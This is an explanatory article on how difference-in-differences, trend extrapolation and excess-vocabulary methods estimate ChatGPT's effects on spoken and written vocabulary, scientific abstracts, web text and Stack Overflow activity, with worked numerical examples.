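# Synthetic control and difference-in-differences designs for measuring how an AI product release changes language and behaviour

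## Why the effect of an AI release is hard to isolate

Difference-in-differences and synthetic control are statistical designs for estimating what an event changed when nobody could run an experiment. Economists have long used them to study laws and political shocks. More recently, researchers have applied them to AI product releases, mostly OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They study outcomes such as the words people write and say, and where people go for help.

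One such question is whether ChatGPT made people say *delve* more often. Early versions of ChatGPT favoured the word over plainer ones such as *explore* or *examine*. Hiromu Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, noticed about a year after the release that he was using it more himself, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, and wanted to know whether other people were too. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for an answer in the transcripts of more than 800,000 podcast episodes. (A large language model is the kind of program that runs behind ChatGPT.)

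Word frequencies change constantly for many reasons, so the simplest method, comparing how often podcasters said *delve* before and after the release, can't isolate ChatGPT's effect. In the same podcasts, *pandemic*, *vaccine* and *mask* surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined as the pandemic ended. Anyone using this method to compare their frequencies before and after November 2022 would wrongly attribute that decline to ChatGPT. *Python* and *gpu* became more common between 2022 and 2024 as machine learning grew, but their case is less clear because ChatGPT presumably contributed to that growth.

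An apparent change in speech can come from a change in how it was transcribed. In a separate set of YouTube transcripts, Yakura and colleagues found a jump in the filler word *um* from about May 2020. They thought it more likely that YouTube had switched to transcription software that writes fillers down than that people had begun to hesitate more. They therefore transcribed every podcast episode with the same model.

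The measured effect also depends on the end date. Relative to the study's estimate of its use without the release, *delve* rose in science and technology podcasts after the release, peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below that estimate. Comparing 2022 with early 2024 would therefore show a rise, but using 2026 as the end date might well show a fall.

A raw count doesn't show the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same outcome without the release. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the product was released. Part of any observed change may come from a secular trend, a long-running change that began before the release and would have continued without it. To estimate the counterfactual, researchers compare a treated unit, which is a word, platform, community, place or person exposed to the release, with a control unit, which they assume was unexposed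 or much less exposed.

### Difference-in-differences in numbers

Suppose that ChatGPT favours *delve* and neither favours nor avoids *borrow*. The invented figures below show how many of every 10,000 podcast episodes contain each word.

| | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *delve* (treated) | 200 | 290 | +90 |
| *borrow* (control) | 500 | 530 | +30 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | **+60** |

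The before-and-after count for *delve* gives 90. But *borrow* gained 30 over the same period, perhaps because podcasts grew longer and any given word had a better chance of coming up. If *delve* would have gained 30 for the same reason, its counterfactual is 230, and the release accounts for the remaining 60. Difference-in-differences is just this subtraction, the before-to-after change in the treated group minus the same change in the control group:

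$$\hat{\tau} = (\bar{Y}_{T,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{T,\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{C,\text{before}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average outcome, $T$ marks the treated group and $C$ the control group. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes it as an advantage of the design that the groups can start at quite different levels, since the first subtraction removes whatever is constant about each group. It therefore does not matter that *borrow* starts out two and a half times as common as *delve*.

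The estimated effect also depends on the choice of scale, which is easy to overlook. *Borrow* gained 30 episodes, or 6 per cent. If longer podcasts raise every word by the same proportion, *delve* would have reached 212 episodes without the release, and the effect is 78 episodes. Researchers who expect proportional changes usually take natural logarithms first. On that scale, *delve* rose by 0.372 and *borrow* by 0.058, a difference of 0.313, or about 31 log points (a log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, close to one per cent when changes are small). For a change this large, log points and percentages differ noticeably, and 31 log points is 37 per cent above the counterfactual.

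So the same four numbers yield an effect of 60 or of 78, and both calculations are correct. The two groups can share both an absolute and a proportional trend only if they start at the same level or the control group does not change. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* similarly notes that wages that would have moved in parallel in dollars need not do so in logarithms. Word frequencies differ enormously, so a shared proportional trend is usually more believable, and Yakura and colleagues used logarithms in their analysis across many words.

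### What the subtraction assumes

Subtraction estimates an effect only if certain assumptions hold. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three for the two-group, two-period case: parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover.

Parallel trends is the assumption that treated and control groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Write $Y(0)$ for the outcome without the release and $Y(1)$ for the outcome with it. The quantity of interest is the average effect on the treated group after the release:

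$$\tau = E[Y_{\text{after}}(1) - Y_{\text{after}}(0) \mid T]$$

The data contain the first term and can never contain the second. Parallel trends fills the gap by adding the control group's change to the treated group's starting level:

$$E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) \mid T] = E[Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid T] + E[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid C]$$

Substituting the second line into the first recovers the subtraction from the table. The survey article *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) illustrates the idea with Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded and others did not. The expanding states may have differed from the rest, but the method still works if insurance coverage would on average have changed by the same amount in both groups had no state expanded. This means that comparing unlike groups can introduce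 bias, as long as the bias is the same size in both periods.

Researchers use "no anticipation" to mean that nobody changed their behaviour early because they knew a treatment was planned. Shops might break this assumption, for instance, by cutting staff before a wage law comes into force. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that, read literally, the assumption is only that a future treatment has no effect on past outcomes, which is true of every cause. For ChatGPT, no anticipation looks like the least worrying of the three assumptions, since the public had no launch date to prepare for. A related problem is that companies were already selling writing tools built on OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 model before November 2022, so the "before" period contained some machine-written text.

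The no-spillover assumption is that the release did not change the outcomes of the control units. It is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) points out that the usual statement of parallel trends already depends on it, because that statement assumes that no unit is exposed to the treatment of others. For example, if the release leads people to replace *explore* with *delve*, it reduces the use of *explore*, which makes that word a poor control.

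A failure of any of the three feeds straight into the estimate:

$$\text{estimate} = \tau + (g_T - g_C) - a - s$$

In this expression $g_T$ and $g_C$ are the changes the treated and control groups would have had without the release, $a$ is the effect the coming release had on the treated group before it happened, and $s$ is the effect of the release on the control group. If *delve* would have gained 50 episodes without the release and *borrow* only 30, the true effect in the invented table is 40, not 60. If instead the release pushed *borrow* down by 10, the true effect is 50. The four numbers in the table are the same in each case, so the evidence for choosing between these readings must come from earlier years, other control groups, or knowledge of who used what.

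### How a chatbot differs from a state law

The best-known modern model for difference-in-differences is a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with that in neighboring eastern Pennsylvania, which had not. Synthetic control goes back to 2003, when Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal estimated the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. They compared its economy with a weighted average of other Spanish regions, choosing weights that made the average resemble the Basque economy before the violence.

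Both designs suit events of that kind because the event reaches some places and not others. A minimum wage takes effect in a defined area on a known date, and anyone can look up which restaurants it covers. Pennsylvania's restaurants are largely unaffected, so their trend can be used to estimate what would have happened without the new minimum wage. With a widely used AI system, it is much harder to tell who is affected and to find a comparison group that isn't.

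OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world at once. A staggered rollout, by state or by year, would have let researchers use the places that got it later as controls for those that got it earlier. Some studies make use of the few countries without official access, but those countries tend to differ from the rest in many other ways.

Uptake of ChatGPT was also very fast. It had a million sign-ups within five days (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*) and more than 100 million users within two months, which made it, according to Scientific American, the fastest-growing consumer application in history. 문 also reports 100 million users at the end of the first year, but that figure counts only people active in a given week, as do the later figures here. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, expected 700 million in the first week of August 2025, up from 500 million at the end of March (Willison,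 2025). The number was 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and above one billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

The newest figure is from 2 December 2026, when OpenAI told a press briefing that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (东方财富网, *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围*, 2026). All these later numbers come from OpenAI itself, and some of its milestones also cover other products. For example, the billion active users it announced in July 2026 included people who used its programming tool Codex.

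Rapid adoption makes the effect of a release easier to detect in one way and harder in another. A sudden change at a known date stands out against long-term trends, which are slow for most ordinary words, but fast uptake soon leaves few people who could serve as controls. Exposure also kept growing after the release. Twelve times as many people now use ChatGPT each week as did a year after it came out, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users were sending 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The period "after the release" therefore covers a rather small exposure in early 2023 and a very large one in 2026.

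Researchers also have no public list of who used the product. OpenAI knows which accounts were active but publishes only aggregated data. The regional charts in OpenAI's report begin in July 2023, seven months after the release, and show growth relative to that month, so they don't cover the first months, which a before-and-after design needs most. Such charts also can't show whether a particular podcast host had ever opened ChatGPT.

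Researchers work around this by sorting units according to how exposed they probably were. They compare words that ChatGPT favours with words it does not, or forums whose questions a chatbot can answer with forums whose questions it cannot. This dilutes the estimated effect, because an exposed group can include many people who don't use ChatGPT. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of speakers in a treated group use ChatGPT and that each of them says *delve* 50 per cent more often as a result. If users and non-users began at the same rate, the group average rises by only 10 per cent. A small estimate may therefore reflect a weak effect on many people or a strong effect on a few, and researchers cannot tell which from the group average alone.

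The last difference threatens the designs most. People who never open a chatbot still read e-mails, articles and abstracts that other people wrote with one, and they talk to colleagues who have picked up its vocabulary. New Jersey's minimum wage did not spread to Pennsylvania restaurants through this kind of contact. Yakura and colleagues illustrate how words can spread with a computer simulation in which speakers copy words from their neighbours in a network. When one well-connected source keeps repeating a word, it reaches speakers who have no direct contact with that source. If real language works at all like this, a control subject without a ChatGPT account is less exposed than a user, but still exposed.

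### Three quantities under one name

Studies of "the effect of ChatGPT on language" do not all measure the same thing, and much apparent disagreement between them comes from this.

Some studies estimate the share of text that an AI wrote or edited, which describes documents rather than authors' own vocabulary. Suppose *delve* appears in 1 per cent of abstracts that authors write alone and 5 per cent of those that ChatGPT has edited. If ChatGPT edits 30 per cent of the abstracts, *delve* will appear in 2.2 per cent of the whole set, more than double the original rate, even though no author's own vocabulary has changed. To estimate the share of edited text from the word's frequency, researchers need a good estimate of the 5 per cent figure, which changes whenever OpenAI changes the model.

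Other researchers want to measure the change in what people produce unaided. Written text is poor evidence for this because, as the abstracts show, a writer can paste in a word without having adopted it. Yakura and colleagues therefore studied speech, and they excluded podcast episodes that sounded scripted, since a host can read a chatbot's sentences aloud. Conversely, a person who used ChatGPT heavily in 2023 and then stopped might go on saying *delve* for years while producing no AI-edited text.

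The total effect on society is larger than either. It includes people who picked up a word second-hand, writers who now strike out *delve* because readers take it as a sign of machine prose, and any effect the release had on every word and group alike. Difference-in-differences cannot recover that last part even in principle, because the subtraction removes any change that treated and control units share. If ChatGPT had made all podcasts wordier, so that *delve* and *borrow* each gained 30 episodes as a result, the table above would still show 60. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have affected all words to some degree, including their controls, but argue that the gap between favoured and neutral words is still informative. Their argument reasonably supports using the gap as evidence that ChatGPT's preferences reached human speech, but the gap does not measure how much ChatGPT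 changed the language.

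## Comparing word use with its own earlier trend

Some studies have no control group at all and build the counterfactual from the outcome's own past. Statisticians call this design an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a line to the values from before the event, extend it past the event, and take the distance between the observed value and the line as the effect:

$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_t - (\hat{k} + \hat{b}\,t)$$

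The level $\hat{k}$ and the slope $\hat{b}$ come only from data before the release. In the invented podcast figures, suppose *delve* appeared in 180, 190 and 200 of every 10,000 episodes in the three years before the release. The line reaches 210 in the following year and the observed figure is 290, so the estimated effect is 80 more episodes per 10,000.

Comparing word use with its own earlier trend is useful for a product that reaches almost everyone, because there is no control group for the release to contaminate. The estimate also includes changes that difference-in-differences would subtract, such as ChatGPT making every podcast wordier. But it includes all other changes too. If podcasts grew longer that year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, the extra length counts as an effect of the release. Researchers must therefore assume that the earlier trend would have continued without the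 release and that nothing else changed it at about the same time.

### Excess vocabulary

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The paper applies it to words in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

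Their basic measure is document frequency, the share of a year's abstracts that contain a word at least once. An abstract that contains *crucial* five times counts once. To project a word's frequency in 2024, they took its 2022 frequency and added twice its rise from 2021 to 2022:

$$h_{2024} = f_{2022} + 2\max(f_{2022} - f_{2021},\, 0)$$

Here $f$ is the observed frequency of a word and $h$ is its expected frequency. If a word had been declining, the paper held $h$ at the word's 2022 level, which makes $h$ higher and the excess smaller than if the decline had been projected forward. The paper left out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected word use that year.

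Excess vocabulary is the amount by which a word's frequency exceeds this projection. Kobak and colleagues measure it as both the gap, $f - h$, and the ratio, $f/h$, between the observed frequency $f$ and the projected frequency $h$. The ratio is more useful for finding excess use of rare words, and the gap for common ones. If a word appears in 1 per cent of abstracts instead of a projected 0.1 per cent, its ratio is 10 but its gap is only 0.9 percentage points. If it appears in 60 per cent instead of a projected 50 per cent, its ratio is only 1.2 but its gap is 10 points. In 2024, *delves* was 28 times as frequent as projected, and *potential* had a gap of 5.2 points.

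Word use changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for each year from 2013 to 2023. Epidemics produced high ratios for a few rare words, such as *zika* at 40 times its expected frequency in 2017, but no word had a gap above one percentage point between 2013 and 2019. They found 190 excess words in 2021, during the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. They sorted the words into content words and style words without knowing which year each came from. Nearly all the pandemic words were content words, such as *remdesivir*, while nearly all the 2024 words were style words, such as *showcasing*, and two thirds of those style words were verbs. New research topics can explain a surge of content words much more easily than a surge of style words.

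The gap also gives a lower bound on how many abstracts a language model wrote or edited. If the share of abstracts containing *potential* is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and language models caused the increase, they must have processed at least 5.2 per cent of all abstracts, because each abstract can add only one to the count. The true share may be much higher, since a model can edit an abstract without inserting *potential*.

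Counting abstracts that contain any word from a set finds more AI-assisted abstracts than counting a single word. A set of 291 rare style words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including *across*, *crucial* and *insights*, gave 13.4. The average, 13.5 per cent for 2024, became the study's best-known result. It is now mostly of historical interest because AI use has grown and a better formula exists.

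### From a lower bound to an estimate

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) derived that formula and applied it to the full text of 1.19 million open-access papers. It used the earlier study's 379 style words but fitted a straight line through five years of data, 2018 to 2022.

Let $\beta$ be the share of papers that a model wrote or edited. Let $h$ be the share of the other papers that contain a given word, and $m$ the share of model-processed papers that contain it. The observed frequency is a mixture of the two:

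$$f = (1-\beta)h + \beta m \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{f-h}{m-h}$$

Researchers observe $f$ and estimate $h$ from the earlier trend. They don't know $m$, which depends on the models people used and what they asked for, but it cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and $\beta$ as small as possible:

$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{f-h}{1-h} \;\ge\; f-h$$

In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained *these*, against the 33 per cent expected from the earlier trend, a gap of 17 percentage points. About a third of the abstracts that language models processed would have contained *these* anyway, so only the other 67 per cent could add to the gap. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 gives 0.25, so models processed at least 25 per cent of abstracts.

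The bound would be exact if every processed paper contained the word. No single word comes close to appearing in all of them, but at least one word from a large enough set might. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore built larger and larger sets by admitting more common words, discarded sets with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the set with the highest bound. For abstracts in December 2025, the 200 rarest words gave a bound of 11 per cent, lower than the word *these* gave alone, while the best set gave 68 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues treat the best set's bound as an estimate because nearly all papers contain a word from that set.

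| Estimated share with signs of model use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods section | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion section | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Whole paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 31 per cent for abstracts in 2024 is more than double the earlier 13.5 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency gaps understating use. The 89 per cent is the share of papers with traces of a model anywhere in them, so a paper counts whether a model drafted all of it or polished one paragraph. Longer texts are also more likely to contain a trace. In random 255-word excerpts from December 2025, the estimates were 68 per cent for Discussion sections and 32 per cent for Methods.

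The researchers checked the procedure by simulating 100,000 documents a year with 500 marker words and a known share of processed texts. The estimate was within two percentage points of the truth at every share they tried. This is good evidence that the formula and the search for the best set work. It does not test the extrapolation, because the simulated human vocabulary did not change over time and the researchers read $h$ directly from the simulated earlier documents.

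With real papers, the extrapolation matters a great deal because the denominator $1-h$ is tiny when most papers already contain a word from the set. In countries with a majority of native English speakers, 92 per cent of papers contained a marker word in 2022 and 96 per cent did in 2025. From that change, the formula gives an estimate of 37 per cent model use. An error of one percentage point in the expected frequency would move this estimate by roughly ten points.

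Holzwarth and colleagues say that a straight-line trend becomes harder to defend the further it extends past 2022. People may pick up the models' words from what they read, as some evidence from unscripted speech suggests, which would make the estimate too high. Writers may also avoid words that readers take as signs of AI, which would make it too low. The researchers do not know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be small and slow compared with direct editing. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70 per cent of respondents used models for help with writing.

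### False effects and placebo years

A word's trend can break because the mix of documents has changed, even if no author writes differently. Suppose a word appears every year in 10 per cent of abstracts in education journals and 2 per cent of all others. If education journals' share of the abstracts in a database grows from 20 to 40 per cent, the word's overall frequency rises from 3.6 to 5.2 per cent.

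*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) covers 398,296 Korean-language abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. In a first run on a year before ChatGPT, phrases such as "conclusion and suggestions" appeared at 33 times their expected frequency because some journals had begun to print section headings inside their abstracts. Lee removed the headings and kept only journals with at least five abstracts in both the base period and the year under study. Kobak and colleagues cleaned 286,744 abstracts to remove similar text, such as copyright notices that a journal starts adding in a particular year.

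After these corrections, the largest excess for any style word in the same placebo test on 2022 was 0.7 percentage points. But an estimate for 2026 extends the trend line four years past its last data point, and errors grow with distance, so Lee ran placebo tests at distances of one to four years. At four years, one very common word was 6.3 points above its trend line, although chatbots could not have caused the rise. A small proportional change can move such common words by several points, so for the main comparison Lee counted only words with at least 1.5 times their expected frequency.

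| Percentage points | Largest placebo excess at same distance | Largest excess of one word | Excess of a word set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 0.1 | no words qualified |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 20.6 |
| January–August 2026 | 2.2 | 16.1 | 33.0 |

For the last column, Lee chose the words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half, so that words which rose by chance in the first half could not inflate the result. Placebo values for word sets chosen this way never exceeded 2.9 points, so the excess in 2025 and 2026 is far too large to be ordinary drift. However, the 2026 figures use five base years and a four-year extrapolation, and Lee couldn't test that exact combination on years before ChatGPT because the data begin in 2017.

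A placebo test can also give researchers a reason not to report an estimate. Lee tried the method on 47,165 Vietnamese abstracts from a platform that journals had joined at different times. In 2025 the verb for "emphasize" was 11 times as frequent as expected, an excess of 3.7 points. But in the placebo year the phrase for "this article" had a larger excess, 9.1 points, so Lee gave no estimate of AI use in Vietnamese.

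### When the treatment began

Korean abstracts showed no excess in 2023. The monthly share of abstracts containing the verb *sisahada* ("suggest, imply") stayed between 3.4 and 7.5 per cent from 2018 to the middle of 2024, with no trend. It then rose to 8.4 per cent in December 2024, 16.4 per cent in December 2025 and 23.4 per cent in April 2026, before levelling off.

Publication delay cannot explain why the change appeared in English about a year before it appeared in the other language. An abstract published in 2024 may have been written in 2023, but nearly all of these articles also have an English abstract, and both abstracts of an article come out on the same day. In 2023, *insights* already appeared in 1.9 per cent of the English abstracts, against an expected 0.5 per cent, and *additionally* in 4.3 per cent, against an expected 1.9 per cent.

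More probably, researchers began using models for their English well before using them for their Korean. Lee discusses an earlier study by Koo, Kim and Kim, which suggested that researchers wrote the Korean abstract themselves and had a model translate it. Early models may also have written worse Korean than English. Lee considers a similar explanation for the even later change in Vietnamese.

Either way, 30 November 2022 is a poor treatment date for Korean abstracts. ChatGPT could not have had an effect before that day, but a group's exposure begins only when it starts using the product for a particular task. A comparison of Korean abstracts from 2022 and 2023 would have shown no effect, and Koo, Kim and Kim, whose data end in 2024, found only modest increases in Korean. Averaging all the years since the release would hide the delay by mixing years of no effect with years of a large one.

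It seems safer to use ChatGPT's release date as a boundary, fitting the trend only to earlier data, and to estimate separately for each language or group when the effect began. Moving the treatment date to late 2024 would fit the Korean data much better, but researchers would then be taking the date from the outcome they want to explain. The release date is useful as evidence partly because nobody chose it by looking at word counts. Companies have also released new models and features so often since then that some launch will lie close to almost any break in a series.

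### AI-written pages on the web

Language models wrote very few web pages before ChatGPT, so the counterfactual share of AI text is close to zero and hardly needs a fitted trend. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots that the non-profit archive Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran each page's text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted the pages that scored at least 0.2.

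In July 2026, 10 per cent of pages passed that threshold, as did 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The lower figure includes many pages that predate ChatGPT, so the higher one is closer to the share for new writing. However, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and those are not a random sample. Pew Research Center notes that Dolezal and colleagues (2026), using a different archive and method, also found 35 per cent for newly published websites.

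The snapshots from before the release also serve as a placebo test. The detector flagged about 1.1 per cent of .com pages throughout 2021 and 2022, when the true share must have been close to zero. Pew Research Center attributes this largely to false positives, because a more accurate commercial version of the detector flagged very few early pages. The flagged share then rose to 1.6 per cent in the first half of 2023 and 9.4 per cent in the first half of 2026.

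The mixture formula also works with the detector's flag in place of a word, and gives at least 8 per cent for 2026. This assumes that the detector's false positive rate stayed constant, an assumption that would be false if people had begun to write more like chatbots. On .edu and .gov pages, the share in 2026 was still only about 1 per cent, though the .gov figure is based on about five flagged pages out of 669.

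Bestvater and colleagues also counted features typical of AI text on pages published after the release. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and a list of words such as *pivotal* and *tapestry* rose from 11.9 to 26.0. These series have no earlier trend to compare with, and the size of the rise depends heavily on the starting point. The listed words had already reached 21.4 by the second half of 2023 and rose only 21 per cent after that, while em dashes barely changed until 2025.

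### Can vocabulary measure how many people use AI?

According to Lee, Topaz and Bahl argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of prevalence and that researchers should not use it to infer what makes people use AI.

Lee's main reply is to report a lower bound, which needs no calibration because it holds regardless of what share of processed texts contains the marker words. This is reasonable, but the bound still depends on the projected trend and on the assumption that the whole surplus comes from model use. If some of it comes from human authors who picked up the words from their reading, the "lower bound" on model use could be too high. Kobak and colleagues admit they cannot separate the two sources, though they too expect the human part to be much smaller.

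Lee also tried to calibrate the measure directly, using 1,437 Korean abstracts that five models produced under sixteen sets of conditions. Lee counted how many contained at least one of the 47 words behind the 33-point excess of 2026. The share was 61 to 70 per cent when the models wrote an abstract of realistic length from a title, 40 to 48 per cent when they rewrote a human draft, and 26 to 35 per cent when they only polished a human abstract. Before polishing, the share was 24 per cent.

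Putting these values into the mixture formula as $m$ gives very different answers. If authors let models draft their abstracts, models processed between 77 and 97 per cent of Korean abstracts in 2026. Polishing alone could not have produced the observed vocabulary, even if every author had asked for it. Nobody knows the real mix of uses, so Topaz and Bahl are right that we can't give a single figure for prevalence.

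The choice of statistic matters about as much. Lee applied the mixture formula of Holzwarth and colleagues to the Korean data and got an estimate of 72 per cent for 2026. For the same journals and months, the estimate was 33 per cent from a set of words and 16 per cent from one word.

Authors' disclosures of AI use provide a separate check on the word counts. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of articles in a single ophthalmology journal, found that articles whose authors disclosed AI writing help used more AI-associated terms than the rest, while ordinary academic terms showed no detectable difference. This supports the link between those terms and AI use, but it doesn't show how common AI use is, because some authors presumably used AI without disclosing it.

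Differences between countries in excess vocabulary may partly reflect how carefully authors edit. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that authors used models in 28 per cent of 2025 papers from the UK and 85 per cent of those from South Korea. Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use models just as often and be better at noticing and removing unnatural words, so the gap may not mean that Korean researchers use AI three times as much.

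### What a break in the trend shows about cause

A sharp break soon after a known event is strong evidence against a slow, long-term trend, which would not be expected to speed up in one particular year. The words involved can also rule out some rival explanations. In Korean abstracts, plain expressions became less common as formal ones became more common, and a new research topic would be unlikely to cause both changes. *Araboda* ("look into") appeared in 1.3 per cent of abstracts in 2026, against an expected 5.7 per cent, and the models that Lee tested almost never used it when they drafted an abstract.

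Timing alone can mislead. The word *gujojeok* ("structural") rose from 2.4 per cent of Korean abstracts in 2022 to 15.1 per cent in 2026, the third-largest excess of any style word. It rose alongside the words typical of model output, and its trend looks just like that of *sisahada*, which models often write. But *gujojeok* appeared in no more than 6 per cent of the model-produced abstracts in any of Lee's sixteen conditions. Perhaps it comes from a model that Lee did not test, or Korean academics may have taken it up for their own reasons.

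In 2026, the plain verb for "take a look at" appeared in 7.3 per cent of the abstracts that contained at least one of five rising words, and in 12.7 per cent of the others. There was no such difference in 2019. Lee reads this as a sign that whole abstracts moved to a new register at once, as they would if a model had rewritten them. This narrows the possible explanations a little, but an author who had adopted the new register without any tool would produce the same pattern.

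The break in the trend does not show which product caused it either. Kobak and colleagues cannot distinguish one language model's influence from another's, and the favoured words change as companies replace their models. Any other event that reached all the journals at the same time could also change the trend in the same way. To check for such an event, researchers still need a control group, meaning a second series that the event would have affected but the chatbot would not.

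## Comparing affected platforms with less affected ones

Question-and-answer websites suit this comparison because they work in much the same way, but in late 2022 ChatGPT could answer the questions on some of them far better than on others. Most of the research concerns Stack Overflow, the largest site where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, counted 674,425 new questions there in the five months before ChatGPT's release and 578,115 in the five months after it, a fall of 14 per cent. Their count has no control group, so part of the fall may come from the Christmas holidays or from a decline that began years earlier.

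### Stack Overflow and four other forums

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used difference-in-differences to remove such influences. They compared the weekly number of posts on Stack Overflow, counting questions and answers together, with the number on four platforms where they expected ChatGPT to matter less.

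Two of the four less affected platforms are mathematics forums, Mathematics Stack Exchange for university-level questions and MathOverflow for research-level ones. The free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams, so it was a poor substitute for either forum. The other two are programming forums, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. ChatGPT could have answered many of their questions, but OpenAI did not offer it in Russia or China, so people there needed a workaround such as a VPN.

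Each pair partly controls for what the other misses. A worldwide slump in programming should also reduce posts on the Russian and Chinese forums, and a change in how English speakers use the web should also appear on the mathematics forums. But an event that affected only English-speaking programmers, such as the layoffs at American technology companies that winter, would not show up on any of the four forums.

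With five platforms and many weeks, researchers usually do the subtraction by regression:

$$\ln(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta\,\text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $p$ is the platform and $t$ is the week. The platform effect $\alpha_p$ removes permanent differences in size, such as the difference between Stack Overflow, with 58 million posts, and MathOverflow, with about 300,000. The week effect $\lambda_t$ removes anything that changes all five platforms by the same proportion in a given week, such as a shared holiday. $\text{Treated}$ equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of 27 November 2022 and zero otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average change in log posts on Stack Overflow minus the average change on the four controls. Each control gets the same weight, so MathOverflow counts as much as Mathematics Stack Exchange, which has more than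 ten times as many posts.

The first draft of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used data from January 2019 and added a term $\theta_p t$, which lets each platform follow its own straight-line trend. It also replaced the logarithm with a function that behaves almost identically for large numbers but can handle weeks with no posts. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.170. To turn this into a percentage, one has to undo the logarithm:

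$$1 - e^{-0.170} = 0.156$$

The comparison implies that Stack Overflow had 15.6 per cent fewer posts than it would have had without ChatGPT. The published version covers January 2022 to May 2023, uses ordinary logarithms and includes platform trends only as a check. Its coefficient of −0.163 corresponds to a 15 per cent fall in posts.

That figure is an average over the six months after the release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each week. Posting began to decline steadily about eight weeks after the release, and the estimated fall levelled off at around 25 per cent by the end of April 2023, when ChatGPT traffic was also at a peak. They compared each week with the last week before the release, which included American Thanksgiving. If Stack Overflow was unusually quiet that week, the weekly estimates understate the fall.

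The study describes 25 per cent as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting a little on the control platforms too. *Does ChatGPT affect users' continuous knowledge contributions in online Q&A communities?* (Li and Zhu, 2025) provides some evidence for this, having found a negative effect on contributions to a Chinese forum. The main result holds without the Russian and Chinese controls. However, the figure is a lower bound only if posting on the five platforms would otherwise have followed parallel trends. If Stack Overflow was already declining relative to the others, the true effect could be smaller than 25 per cent.

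The evidence is also weaker for questions than for posts as a whole. Questions fell by 10 per cent on average (coefficient −0.105, standard error 0.060), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 20 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. Much of the headline result therefore concerns people giving less help rather than asking fewer questions, although they may be giving less help because there are fewer questions to answer.

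### Other possible causes of the fall

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling since at least 2016, by roughly 7,000 a year, from about 110,000 in that year to about 60,000 in 2022. They then fell to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. At the earlier rate, losing those 20,000 weekly posts would have taken nearly three years, so the existing decline cannot explain the whole drop. (The paper's figure of more than five years is inconsistent with its own data.)

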